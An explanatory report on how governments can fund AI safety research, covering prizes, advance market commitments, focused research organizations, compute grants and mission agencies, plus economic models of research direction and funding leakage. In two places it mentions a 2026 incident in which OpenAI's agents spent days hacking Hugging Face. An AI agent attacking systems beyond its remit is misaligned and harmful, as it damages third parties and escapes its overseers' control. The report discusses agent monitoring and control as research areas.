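# Public Funding Instruments for Steering AI Research Toward Safety

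## What it means to steer AI research with public money

A government can use money to change what AI researchers work on. Companies fund most AI research and choose work they expect to sell, so the amount of AI safety research depends largely on how well safety sells. Public money can pay for some of the safety research that companies don't fund. It can take the form of a prize, a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, a budget for a temporary research organization, free computing power, or funding through a public agency with its own mission. Governments have long used some of these instruments in medicine and defence, but they have much less experience with any of them in AI safety.

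### Amount, direction and safety

A policy can change the amount of research people do without changing its direction (which problems they work on), or the reverse. If a government refunds a tenth of every AI company's research spending, the companies will probably do more research, but of the same kinds as before. If the government instead pays fifty engineers to leave product teams and study how attackers steal AI models, the total amount of research may stay the same while its direction shifts.

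Capability research is work to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. An example is finding a way to train an equally good language model with half the computing power. Safety research is work to make AI systems reliable, understandable, secure and controllable by people. An example is software that monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as by running programs and sending messages. The software checks each step an agent takes, and stops the agent or calls a person when a step falls outside the task.

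O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical safety work into 105 areas. They asked experts to rate the areas they knew for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Monitoring of agents scored 4.67 out of 5 on importance and 4.22 on tractability. Eight other areas scored high on importance, but the experts doubted that $10 million would help them much. Some of these involved security engineering, such as managing the keys that protect a trained model from theft, and the rest concerned how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas need larger programmes over several years.

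Only 53 of the 515 invited experts took part, and some areas near the top of the ranking got only three or four ratings, so the exact order means little. The replies also date from the winter of 2024–25, and agents have changed a great deal since then. Despite both problems, it is probably still true that only some safety work fits into a small grant.

### Why companies underpay for safety research

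Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Street lighting is a common example. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that much AI safety research is close to a public good.

One reason is that a safety method is mostly an idea, so rivals can use it once a company publishes it or the people who know it change jobs. A spillover is a benefit or harm from research that falls on people other than those who paid for it. Trout notes that economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets. Exploratory research can also take years of salaries and computing power before anyone knows whether it works, while a rival that waits pays only to copy the result.

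Suppose a monitoring method costs $10 million to develop. It would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies and would prevent $30 million in harm to everyone else. The total benefit would be $50 million, but no company would develop the method, because each would lose $6 million by funding it alone and gain $4 million if another company funded it. All five would come out ahead if they paid $2 million each, but that requires every company to contribute.

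Leaks alone do not justify funding safety over capability. A cheaper training method also leaks to rivals, which is an argument for public support of AI research in general. Safety differs because much of the serious damage an AI system does can fall on people who neither built nor bought it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. In principle, a court can make a developer pay for such damage. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent losses beyond that sum. Preventing rare disasters does not reliably win customers either, and start-ups are under pressure to show revenue quickly.

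This applies to only part of safety research. Companies have a strong reason to stop their chatbots from inventing facts, because whoever solves that problem will gain a large advantage over competitors. Such work improves both the product and its safety, so a government that funds it may be paying for work the company would have done anyway. The gap is probably widest in exploratory work on rare and severe accidents.

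It is hard to say how large the shortfall in funding for AI safety research is. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. He also cites OpenAI's closure of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. All of this suggests that safety gets too little priority, but none of it measures a shortfall in money, and survey respondents can ask for more without giving anything up. Trout also works for an insurer of AI risks, and his article recommends compulsory insurance. But the article also calls public grants essential, and an insurer has no obvious motive to say that.

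### Push, pull and the five instruments

With push funding, such as a grant or a contract, the funder pays before the work is done. With pull funding, the funder promises money in advance but pays only for a result. If the research fails, the funder loses money under push funding, while the researchers or their investors lose it under pull funding. A push funder has to be good at judging people and plans, whereas a pull funder has to define success so exactly that nobody can collect the money for the wrong thing.

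An inducement prize is a sum that a government or charity promises to whoever meets a stated goal first or best. The funder pays after judges confirm the result, and entrants who fail bear their own costs.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if it meets a specification. The funder pays as the product sells. Developers bear the risk that the product does not work, and the funder bears the risk of specifying something that turns out to be of little use.

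A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary non-profit with a full-time team and one technical goal, usually to build a tool or dataset for others to use. A government or philanthropist pays for its staff and equipment while the work goes on, and loses the money if the team misses the goal.

A compute grant is an award of computing time, or of credits to use AI models, in place of cash. Researchers receive it before they have results, so the giver bears the risk of failure. Both governments and companies give compute. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders from a small online grants platform. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI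 and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits. The value of such gifts depends on the price put on the giver's own product, which may be well above the giver's cost of supplying it.

A mission agency is a public body that funds or does research to reach a set goal. Examples are DARPA, the American defence research agency, and ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Taxpayers pay as projects proceed and bear the risk, though the agency's staff can limit the loss by stopping projects that stall. A state AI institute is a mission agency that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The OECD's policy database (2026) describes it as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

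Prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs) are pull funding, and the other three instruments are mostly push funding. The categories overlap, since an agency can also offer a prize or hand out computing time.

### What companies, philanthropists and governments spend

The largest figures are for buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected for 2026 as of October, and gets $720–740 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon (about $220 billion) and Microsoft (about $170 billion). *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a July estimate from the data firm FactSet of nearly $800 billion, which includes finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases) and customers' prepayments.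 These figures do not measure research spending specifically, because a company can use a data centre to train new models or to serve existing ones, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

Other counts measure what investors put into AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025. The OECD counts only venture capital, and gets $109.3 billion for computing infrastructure and hosting in 2025 and $149.4 billion for AI firms in all other industries. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, a similar series, notes that it leaves out publicly traded companies, companies' internal research, government spending and data centres. A count of private investment therefore leaves out most of what Google spends, and start-ups are missing from counts of the big four's capital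 spending. Adding the two would count some dollars twice, because start-ups use investors' money to rent data centres that the big companies have built.

The best list of funding for safety research is Manifund's table, which covers philanthropy. It lists thirteen funders, whose giving adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund calls its numbers best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and its 2025 figure varies with the method of counting. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing new people into the field). Its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund, while Manifund's table has $409 million because it adds a second fund for catastrophic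 risks in general. A commitment can also take years to reach the people doing the work. For example, a recent $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, runs for three years.

None of these counts includes the safety work that AI companies do in their own laboratories, and that may well be the largest omission.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that incentives are weak in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems behave as they should. It says philanthropy is too limited in funding and breadth to make up for this, but the federal government could. If the forecast for 2026 is right, philanthropic funding will have more than tripled in a year, which weakens ARI's point about funding. Its point about breadth is stronger while one foundation provides most of the money.

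Public spending is harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest item. DSIT (2025), the British science ministry, put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in October 2026. That is $161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which makes the 2025/26 budget about $89 million. The money pays for testing companies' models as well as for research. Most other state AI institutes had around $10 million a year in late 2024, according to a count by the Washington think tank CSIS, as reported on the personal website veda.ng.

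American figures are larger but mix safety with other AI research. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* breaks down the National Science Foundation's AI funding. About 6% goes to robustness (keeping systems working under unusual or hostile conditions) and about 2% to interpretability (finding out what happens inside them). If the whole $3.3 billion were divided the same way, the two fields would get some $260 million a year. Adding the state institutes would bring the total to perhaps $400 million of public money a year. More than half of that total assumes that other agencies fund these fields in the same proportions as the National Science Foundation, so the true figure could easily be half as large or twice as large. The total also leaves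 out university grants in Europe and all funding in China.

Whatever the exact number, it is tiny next to company spending. The big four plan to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects in 2026. The £60 million a year that DSIT planned for the AI Security Institute equals about one hour of that spending.

### Useful work per pound

Governments therefore cannot outspend companies on AI research as a whole, and much depends on how they use their smaller budgets. Which funding instrument leads to the most useful safety work per pound or dollar, and under what conditions?

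The size of a budget is a poor measure of how much public money changes AI research, because some of it replaces money others would have spent on the same work. This part is called displacement. If a government pays £10 million for monitoring software and a company then cancels its own £6 million project, the government has bought only £4 million of new work. The effect also depends on how strongly researchers and companies respond to money. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. If safety research becomes 10% cheaper for companies and they do 5% more of it, the elasticity is 0.5 in absolute value.

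New work also needs researchers, who are scarce. Coefficient Giving sees "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Extra funding may only move researchers from one safety project to another, or raise their salaries, unless the instrument draws in people from outside safety research.

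## Why firms choose the research they choose, and what a subsidy changes

Economists call the study of how companies and scientists choose what to research "directed technical change." The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when labour or a material becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews the evidence that prices influence which innovations firms pursue. In one study it cites, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins used Sears catalogues from 1957 to 1993 to follow air conditioners and gas water heaters. When energy prices rose, the models on sale became more efficient, but they found no significant change in the overall amount of technical progress. In this case at least, prices affected which improvements engineers made more than how many they made.

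### How profit sets the direction

Acemoglu's model has two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as petrol and electric cars, and a fixed number of scientists. Scientists keep the profit from selling what they invent, so they work on the technology they expect to earn more from. As they improve one technology, its products become plentiful and their price falls, until scientists can earn as much from one technology as from the other. Other things equal, a technology usually gets more research if it has a bigger market, uses cheaper resources or sells at a bigger markup, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it.

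This outcome can differ from the best one for society for two reasons. Scientists ignore spillovers, such as the damage that petrol cars do to the climate. They also follow markups, and a product can earn a lot per sale without doing much good. Acemoglu puts both into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

best ratio / market ratio = [ (m₁ / m₂) × (1 − h₂) / (1 − h₁) ]ᵏ

The ratio on the left is how advanced technology 2 is compared with technology 1. Here m is the share of a product's price that is markup, and h is the harm an advance does to other people, as a share of the output it adds. If the advance helps them, h is negative. A result of 1 means the market gets the direction right, and a result below 1 means it favours technology 2 too much.

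The exponent k equals σ / (1 − δσ), where σ measures how easily the economy can switch between the two technologies and δ measures how much past progress in a technology helps scientists make further progress in it. A larger σ or δ raises k, so the same markup or spillover shifts the direction of research more. The formula holds only when δσ is below 1. Above that, all the scientists end up working on one technology.

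To apply this to AI, let technology 1 be safety and technology 2 be capability, with equal markups. Suppose an advance in capability harms other people by 10% of the output it adds, and an advance in safety helps them by 50% of the output it adds. The expression in brackets is then 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. The best ratio of capability to safety is 54% of the market's ratio if k is 1.2, and 24% if k is 2.8. The harm and benefit figures are invented, and Acemoglu estimated k only for other fields.

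### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

For automation, Acemoglu compared robots and similar machines with technologies that make workers more productive. He put the harm at 0.07, based on an earlier estimate of how many jobs robots replace and the roughly 15% drop in earnings among people who lose their jobs. Using patents from 66 countries whose workforces are ageing at different speeds, he estimated an exponent of about 2.8. The best ratio of automation to other technology is then 0.93 (1 minus 0.07) to the power of 2.8, or 82% of the market's ratio. The loss to society is modest, at about 1% of consumption.

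For health care, he compared cures with prevention. His estimates imply that markup makes up about 63% of the price of curative products and 32% of the price of preventive ones. Given those markups, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is 43% of the actual ratio, and the loss is about 6% of health care consumption. A separate calculation ignored markups and compared how many years of healthy life a dollar buys across 71 new technologies. It put the best ratio at 58% of the actual one and the loss at 18%.

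The energy estimate uses patents from 3,412 firms in the car industry. If one counts only the damage that carbon emissions do in the United States, the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is 44% of the actual ratio, and the loss is about 3%. If one counts the damage worldwide, the best ratio is practically zero.

So the energy result depends heavily on whose losses are counted. The automation result also depends on the method, and one alternative way of running the regression changes the 82% to 34%. Acemoglu calls all of this suggestive, which seems right. The individual numbers are less reliable than the general lesson that a harm of a few per cent can shift the direction of research by a much larger percentage.

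Acemoglu also names distortions that he did not try to measure, including fashion among researchers. He suggests that many people in AI most admire systems that match human performance at a task, which draws them towards automation and away from tools that help people do the task.

### Crowding into popular problems

In Acemoglu's model, markups and spillovers push research in the wrong direction. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that this can happen even if inventors receive the full value of what they invent, because too many of them work on the most rewarding, or "hot", problems.

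The simplest version of their argument has two researchers and two problems, one worth 100 and the other 60. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If both choose the first problem, society can expect 75 and each researcher can expect half of that, or 37.5. Moving to the second problem would bring a researcher only 30, so both stay. If they split up, society could expect 50 from the first problem and 30 from the second, or 80 in total. The researcher who joins a colleague on the first problem can expect 37.5 but adds only 25 to what society can expect. The other 12.5 comes out of the colleague's expected reward.

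Patents don't solve this, because a patent gives someone ownership of a solution, and nobody owns an unsolved problem. The losses also build up over time. Researchers rush to solve good problems that could have waited, and whenever one researcher succeeds, the others bear the cost of switching to a new problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani therefore favour subsidies for lines of research that are less profitable or less likely to succeed. These could be grants, prizes or government purchases, funded partly by levies on patent profits.

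The result depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work and how hard it is for them to change fields. If they could change fields freely and never duplicated work, the best approach could be to put everyone on the most valuable problem, then the next most valuable, and so on. Research on AI models probably involves a good deal of duplicated work and requires researchers to retrain when they change fields, though nobody seems to have measured either effect for safety research.

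Crowding can also happen within safety research. A government that treats safety as a single field may fund a tenth team working on a popular method while nobody works on a less popular one.

### What a subsidy has to outbid

Suppose a company has one team, which can do either of two projects at a cost of £40 million. The values to society in this table include the value to the company.

| | Capability project | Safety project |
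|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40 | 40 |
| Value to the company | 100 | 10 |
| Value to society | 80 | 120 |
| Company's profit | 60 | −30 |
| Society's net gain | 40 | 80 |

The company chooses the capability project because it would earn 60 from it and lose 30 on the safety project. To make the company switch, the government has to cover the loss of 30 and replace the 60 the company gives up, so the subsidy has to be 90. Society gains 40 from the switch.

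The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to the company, so it is not a loss to society. But taxes also discourage some useful work and investment. If this damage came to more than about 44p for each pound raised, the cost of raising 90 would exceed the gain of 40, and the government should not pay the subsidy.

The subsidy can be much smaller if the company can do both projects, for instance by hiring a second team for another 40. The capability project then goes ahead as before, and the government only has to cover the loss of 30 on the safety project. Society gains 80 instead of 40, for a third of the subsidy.

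This assumes that 40 is a fair measure of what the second team would otherwise have produced. If the company hires the team away from another safety project, most of the gain disappears. The benefit of a subsidy for extra work therefore depends on the supply of people not already working on safety, such as security engineers from other industries or new graduates.

Higher AI profits also affect the two subsidies differently. If the capability project were worth 200 to the company, the government would have to pay 190 to make the team switch. The subsidy for a second team would still be 30 unless the AI boom also raised salaries, which it probably would. Even so, a government with a small budget should generally try to add safety teams rather than outbid a company's best product.

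A government can also make the capability project less profitable. The project is worth 100 to the company but 80 to society, so it does 20 worth of harm to other people. If the company had to pay for that harm, its profit on the project would fall to 40, and a subsidy of 70 would be enough to make the team switch.

### When a temporary subsidy is enough

In the example, the company goes back to capability work as soon as the subsidy ends. It might not if the subsidised research makes later research in the same field more attractive.

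*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) studies an economy that can use "clean" or "dirty" inputs. Dirty technology starts ahead. It has the larger market, and researchers can build on what they already know about it, so they keep improving it and it stays ahead. Economists call this path dependence. A subsidy or tax can move researchers to clean technology for a while. Once clean technology is good enough, researchers choose it because it is profitable without support, and the government can withdraw that support.

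This works only if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes for customers to switch from dirty to clean. Dirty technology keeps improving while the government waits, so a later start means a longer transition with slow economic growth.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. A subsidy redirects research but does not charge anyone for pollution from existing power stations. A tax does, and it also makes clean research more attractive. But a government relying on the tax alone to redirect research would have to set it higher than the pollution itself justifies.

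Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, disputes the need for a big initial push. He argues that newcomers seldom start from nothing. Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries, and the inventors of the modern solar cell used earlier research on silicon. Donald estimates from patent citations that such knowledge spillovers were large enough to keep American transport and electricity from being locked into dirty technology.

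Spillovers between technologies make a big difference to the subsidy. Donald measures subsidies against the usual gap between what an innovation is worth to society and what it earns its inventor. Without these spillovers, his best subsidy for clean transport starts at about 348% of that gap. With them and a proper carbon price, it averages 38% over the first century.

Donald also finds that a policy can change the direction of research quickly or change it a great deal in the long run, but not both. Large spillovers help the technology that is behind catch up, so a new policy takes effect sooner. They also help the other technology keep up afterwards, so the final shift is smaller. In his simulations, a carbon price of $51 a ton and a 30% subsidy nearly double the quality of clean technology relative to dirty, but half the change takes more than 80 years.

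These results may carry over to some AI safety research. Some AI researchers hope to replace today's models with systems designed to be safe from the start. These systems would compete with existing models, as electric cars compete with petrol cars, and they would start far behind. A temporary subsidy might be enough if they could ever match ordinary models on usefulness.

Monitoring software, by contrast, works alongside a capable model and does not replace it, so better monitoring will not drive capability research out of the market. A subsidy could still end early if the software became cheap enough for companies to maintain themselves. Otherwise, the work would stop when the subsidy ended. Safety researchers also use the same models, chips and programming tools as capability researchers, which suggests that spillovers between the two are large. If Donald's reasoning holds here, funding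 for safety would take effect fairly quickly but would have to continue.

He also finds that a subsidy for clean technology alone does little to cut emissions, because it makes the whole economy more productive and some of the extra production is dirty. Even a carbon price set at a tenth of the true damage removes most of the loss compared with the best policy. A subsidy for AI safety could have a similar problem if companies responded to safer models by using them for riskier tasks. The equivalent of a carbon price would be a rule that makes developers pay for the damage their systems do, such as legal liability backed by the compulsory insurance that Trout recommends.

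### Steering for workers' incomes

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) write about AI directly in *Steering Technological Progress*, but their subject is workers' incomes. They ask how a government could guide innovation to raise demand for labour and create better-paid jobs. Applying their results to safety research extends their argument.

In their framework, an innovation's value to workers depends on how well it complements their labour, the relative income of the workers it affects, and labour's share in producing the goods involved. Steering is worth more where social safety nets are inefficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises at first, then falls as the best policy shifts towards redistributing income.

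The point about safety nets also seems to apply to AI accidents, where compensation ordered by a court or paid by an insurer plays a similar role. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can pay for the loss, so a government has less reason to steer research towards preventing it. If an accident kills many people or costs more than the developer owns, compensation cannot make up for the harm, and prevention is worth more. The shift towards redistribution applies less easily, because a government cannot compensate for a death with cash as it can for a lost wage.

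### The safety work that companies fund and neglect

The safety project in the subsidy example was worth 10 to the company, but the value of real safety projects to companies varies a great deal. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into eleven areas, two of which were empty, and considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful.

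| Area | Papers | What the work does for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in demanding settings, such as driverless cars |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous properties) | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and reassure customers |
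| Power-seeking (whether models try to gain resources or influence) | 3 | Could make agents less capable and less valuable |
| Honesty | 3 | Would make products more reliable, but much of the work is still theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's models with stronger guarantees) | 2 | Does little for current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
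| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Could alarm the public and increase legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Will help agents work together, but blame for accidents is hard to assign |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) | 0 | Could allow a company to use models it does not fully trust |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and each gives companies something they can use or sell. The clearest case is training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique and which turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Companies favour the parts of this area that produce useful results soon, and have less reason to work on speculative methods, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

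Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect the company's history and values more than its commercial incentives. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reason to keep robustness research secret, since attackers could use it. Some of DeepMind's work on interacting agents was not counted because it fell outside the search criteria.

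Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They thought three areas would probably stay neglected without outside money: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Some of the reasons may have changed since 2024. For example, they expected companies to neglect multi-agent safety partly because it is hard to assign blame when several systems cause an accident. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, but blame is still hard to assign when agents from different companies interact.

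The case of model organisms shows that a safety project can have negative value to a company. If the company's own research shows that its product may be unsafe, a court is more likely to find the company negligent after an accident. If this risk lowers the value of the safety project in the example from 10 to −20, the subsidy needed for a second team rises from 30 to 60. A law protecting companies from penalties for such research could be cheaper than the larger subsidy.

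*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a newer count that covers more papers and defines safety more broadly. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems with products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

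But the figure for universities was 6%, and universities do not sell chatbots, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to a lack of data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and how those products fail, and outside researchers can rarely see them. A grant to a university would do little to give them access. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give researchers structured access to the data, probably in return for some protection from legal liability.

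Both counts end before AI agents became as capable and widespread as they are in 2026, so a government should not use either as a current list of gaps. They are better evidence about incentives, which probably change more slowly than research topics. Public funding can also be justified for research that companies already do. Companies have plenty of reason to develop safety evaluations, but also an incentive to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support independent work on evaluations however much companies spend.

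### Can governments judge direction better?

Companies neglect some safety research, but governments won't necessarily choose well. Acemoglu accepts that officials could do worse than the market. He cites research showing that recent Chinese industrial policy did not raise firms' productivity, and that top-down incentives distorted the direction of academic research there. Governments have done better when they supported broad sectors, as South Korea did with heavy industry and chemicals.

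Acemoglu would limit what governments have to judge. In his view, they should correct for markups and spillovers, which they can measure without superior technical knowledge, and let companies and scientists decide which inventions look promising. This works fairly well for carbon emissions because economists can estimate the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, for which Acemoglu uses a figure of $185.

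Setting a subsidy according to the public benefit of the research works less well for AI safety. Nobody can put a reliable price on the harm from releasing a poorly tested model, and the most serious accidents have not happened yet. A government can be fairly confident that better monitoring benefits people outside the company, but its estimate of that benefit could be wrong by a factor of ten. The case for funding several kinds of neglected work at a moderate scale, and continuing those that prove useful, is therefore much stronger than the case for a very large bet on one method.

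Korinek similarly argues in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that an innovation's effects on jobs are hard to judge before it is invented. He would subsidise innovations that benefit workers only if they can be identified. The problem is sometimes easier in safety research, because a funder can choose a project's purpose at the start. But the history of training on human feedback shows that a project's purpose does not determine its effects.

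Companies also have their own reasons to invest in safety. An accident can ruin a product's reputation, regulators may demand proof that a system is safe, and many employees care about the risks. Figures from Strauss and colleagues give this view some support. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' generative AI papers (between 15% and 18%, depending on how one reads the totals) than of universities' (12% or 13%).

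Delaney and colleagues agree that reducing large-scale risks was an important founding motive for all three companies they reviewed. They doubt that this is enough, because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow, and it is unclear how good intentions affect which projects companies choose. Companies' own incentives to do safety research are strongest where safety improves the product, so these incentives are a weak argument against funding research on model organisms or safety by design.

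Regulation and customer demand do affect how large a subsidy needs to be. If either raised the value of the safety project in the example from 10 to 45, the company could cover the cost of a second team without a subsidy. A government that still paid 30 would get no new research for its money. The company knows what the project is worth to it, and the government usually doesn't, so the company can gain by claiming that it wouldn't do the work without a subsidy.

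## How much of the money becomes new safety research

Besides funding work that companies had already planned, public money can raise pay for people already in the field or support projects that funders count as safety research but that mainly make AI systems more capable.

### Following £10 million through three leaks

A simple formula puts the three losses together:

net new safety work = (1 − pay leak) × (1 − displacement) × (1 − relabelled share)

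The pay leak is the share of the money that raises researchers' pay without adding any research. In the formula, displacement is a share of the work that remains after the pay leak. The relabelled share is the part of the new work that is really capability research, because an applicant gave an old project a new name or because a project sincerely intended as safety research turned out mainly to raise capability.

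Suppose a government spends £10 million, and the three leaks are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25. Higher pay absorbs £3 million, which leaves £7 million of work. Others would have funded £1.4 million of that, so £5.6 million of it is new. A quarter of the new work, £1.4 million, is capability research. That leaves £4.2 million of new safety research, or £0.42 per pound spent.

The inputs are invented because nobody has measured all three leaks for AI safety, and the evidence on each comes mostly from other fields. The formula also treats the leaks as separate, but they can overlap. For example, if a government programme pushes up salaries, companies may hire fewer safety researchers, and a careless calculation would count the same loss twice. Displacement can also be negative. If a grant persuades a company to add its own money, a pound of public spending can produce more than a pound of new work.

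### Higher pay for the same researchers

Most research spending goes to salaries, and scientists take years to train. If a government suddenly spends more on research, it may end up paying existing scientists more. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with American survey data on the wages of scientific staff. Federal research spending raised wages significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, the true effect is 67–77% of the estimate, and the remaining 23–33% goes to higher wages.

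Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such rise in pay. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the increase, since a general boom in engineering would probably have raised their pay too.

Higher wages also affect employers who get no public money. In Goolsbee's example, a computer manufacturer has to pay its engineers more because the government is hiring electrical engineers for defence. Its research becomes more expensive, so it does less. In AI this effect could be partly welcome, because companies may do slightly less capability research if a safety programme makes engineers more expensive. But the programme would also raise costs for university groups and small non-profits that work on safety without a grant.

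The size of the pay leak depends on how much of the budget is salaries and on how many more hours of research people offer when pay rises:

pay leak = salary share × 1 / (1 + e)

Here e is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which research hours rise when pay rises by 1%. If e is 1, a 10% increase in salary spending raises pay by about 5% and hours by about 5%, so half of the extra salary money goes to higher pay instead of more research. If salaries are 60% of the budget, the pay leak is 0.30 when e is 1 and 0.15 when e is 3.

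Some evidence suggests that e can be fairly high. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied public research funding across OECD countries and among French firms. Where funding rose, the number of research workers rose much more than their pay did. They suggest that researchers may have come from other industries or from abroad. These findings are correlations, though, and most of their causal estimates for jobs and wages were too imprecise to be conclusive.

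The two findings may be compatible. A country cannot quickly double its number of physicists, but one industry can hire physicists from another. AI safety is a small field next to a very large one, so it should be able to grow by hiring from capability research and software security, provided people there can be persuaded to change subject.

### The cost of changing topic

The best evidence on getting scientists to change topics comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own topics, but it also publishes requests for applications on topics it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists switch.

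Myers compared the wording of each request for applications with that of a scientist's earlier work to measure how similar they were, and then looked at who applied. The abstract of his working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reports that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers regards a shift of that size as small. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives the example of a scientist who is developing a vaccine against one virus and is asked to develop one against another, using the same laboratory animal and approach.

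Dinerstein, writing about the same working paper, puts the necessary award at about 65% above what the scientist could get by staying put. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of four times the funds, and the two figures probably use different starting points. If none of the premium paid for research, a safety programme would lose 39% of its money with a 65% premium and 75% with a fourfold award. In practice the loss would be smaller, because some of the premium pays for new equipment that the work requires.

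Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how close a request was to their earlier work than on the money offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a programme on the theft of AI models should attract security engineers for much less money than specialists in computer vision. Switching is also hard mainly for people who have already begun their careers, which is a reason to fund doctoral students as well as established groups.

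Targeted grants can still be worth the money even though switching is expensive. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued them tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. Dinerstein reports that winning such a grant raised a scientist's publications by 16–24% without changing their quality, as measured by the standing of the journals. But many winners returned to their old subjects when the money ran out, and Myers thought that lasting change would probably take much larger and more sustained funding.

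### Work that others would have funded

Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. Simply comparing government and company spending can also mislead. Both fund promising fields, so their spending can rise together even if neither affects the other.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Committees score applications, and each institute within the NIH funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality. If ten applications on one approach to one disease fall close to the cutoff, about five should get money. If seven do, that area has received two extra grants, more or less by luck.

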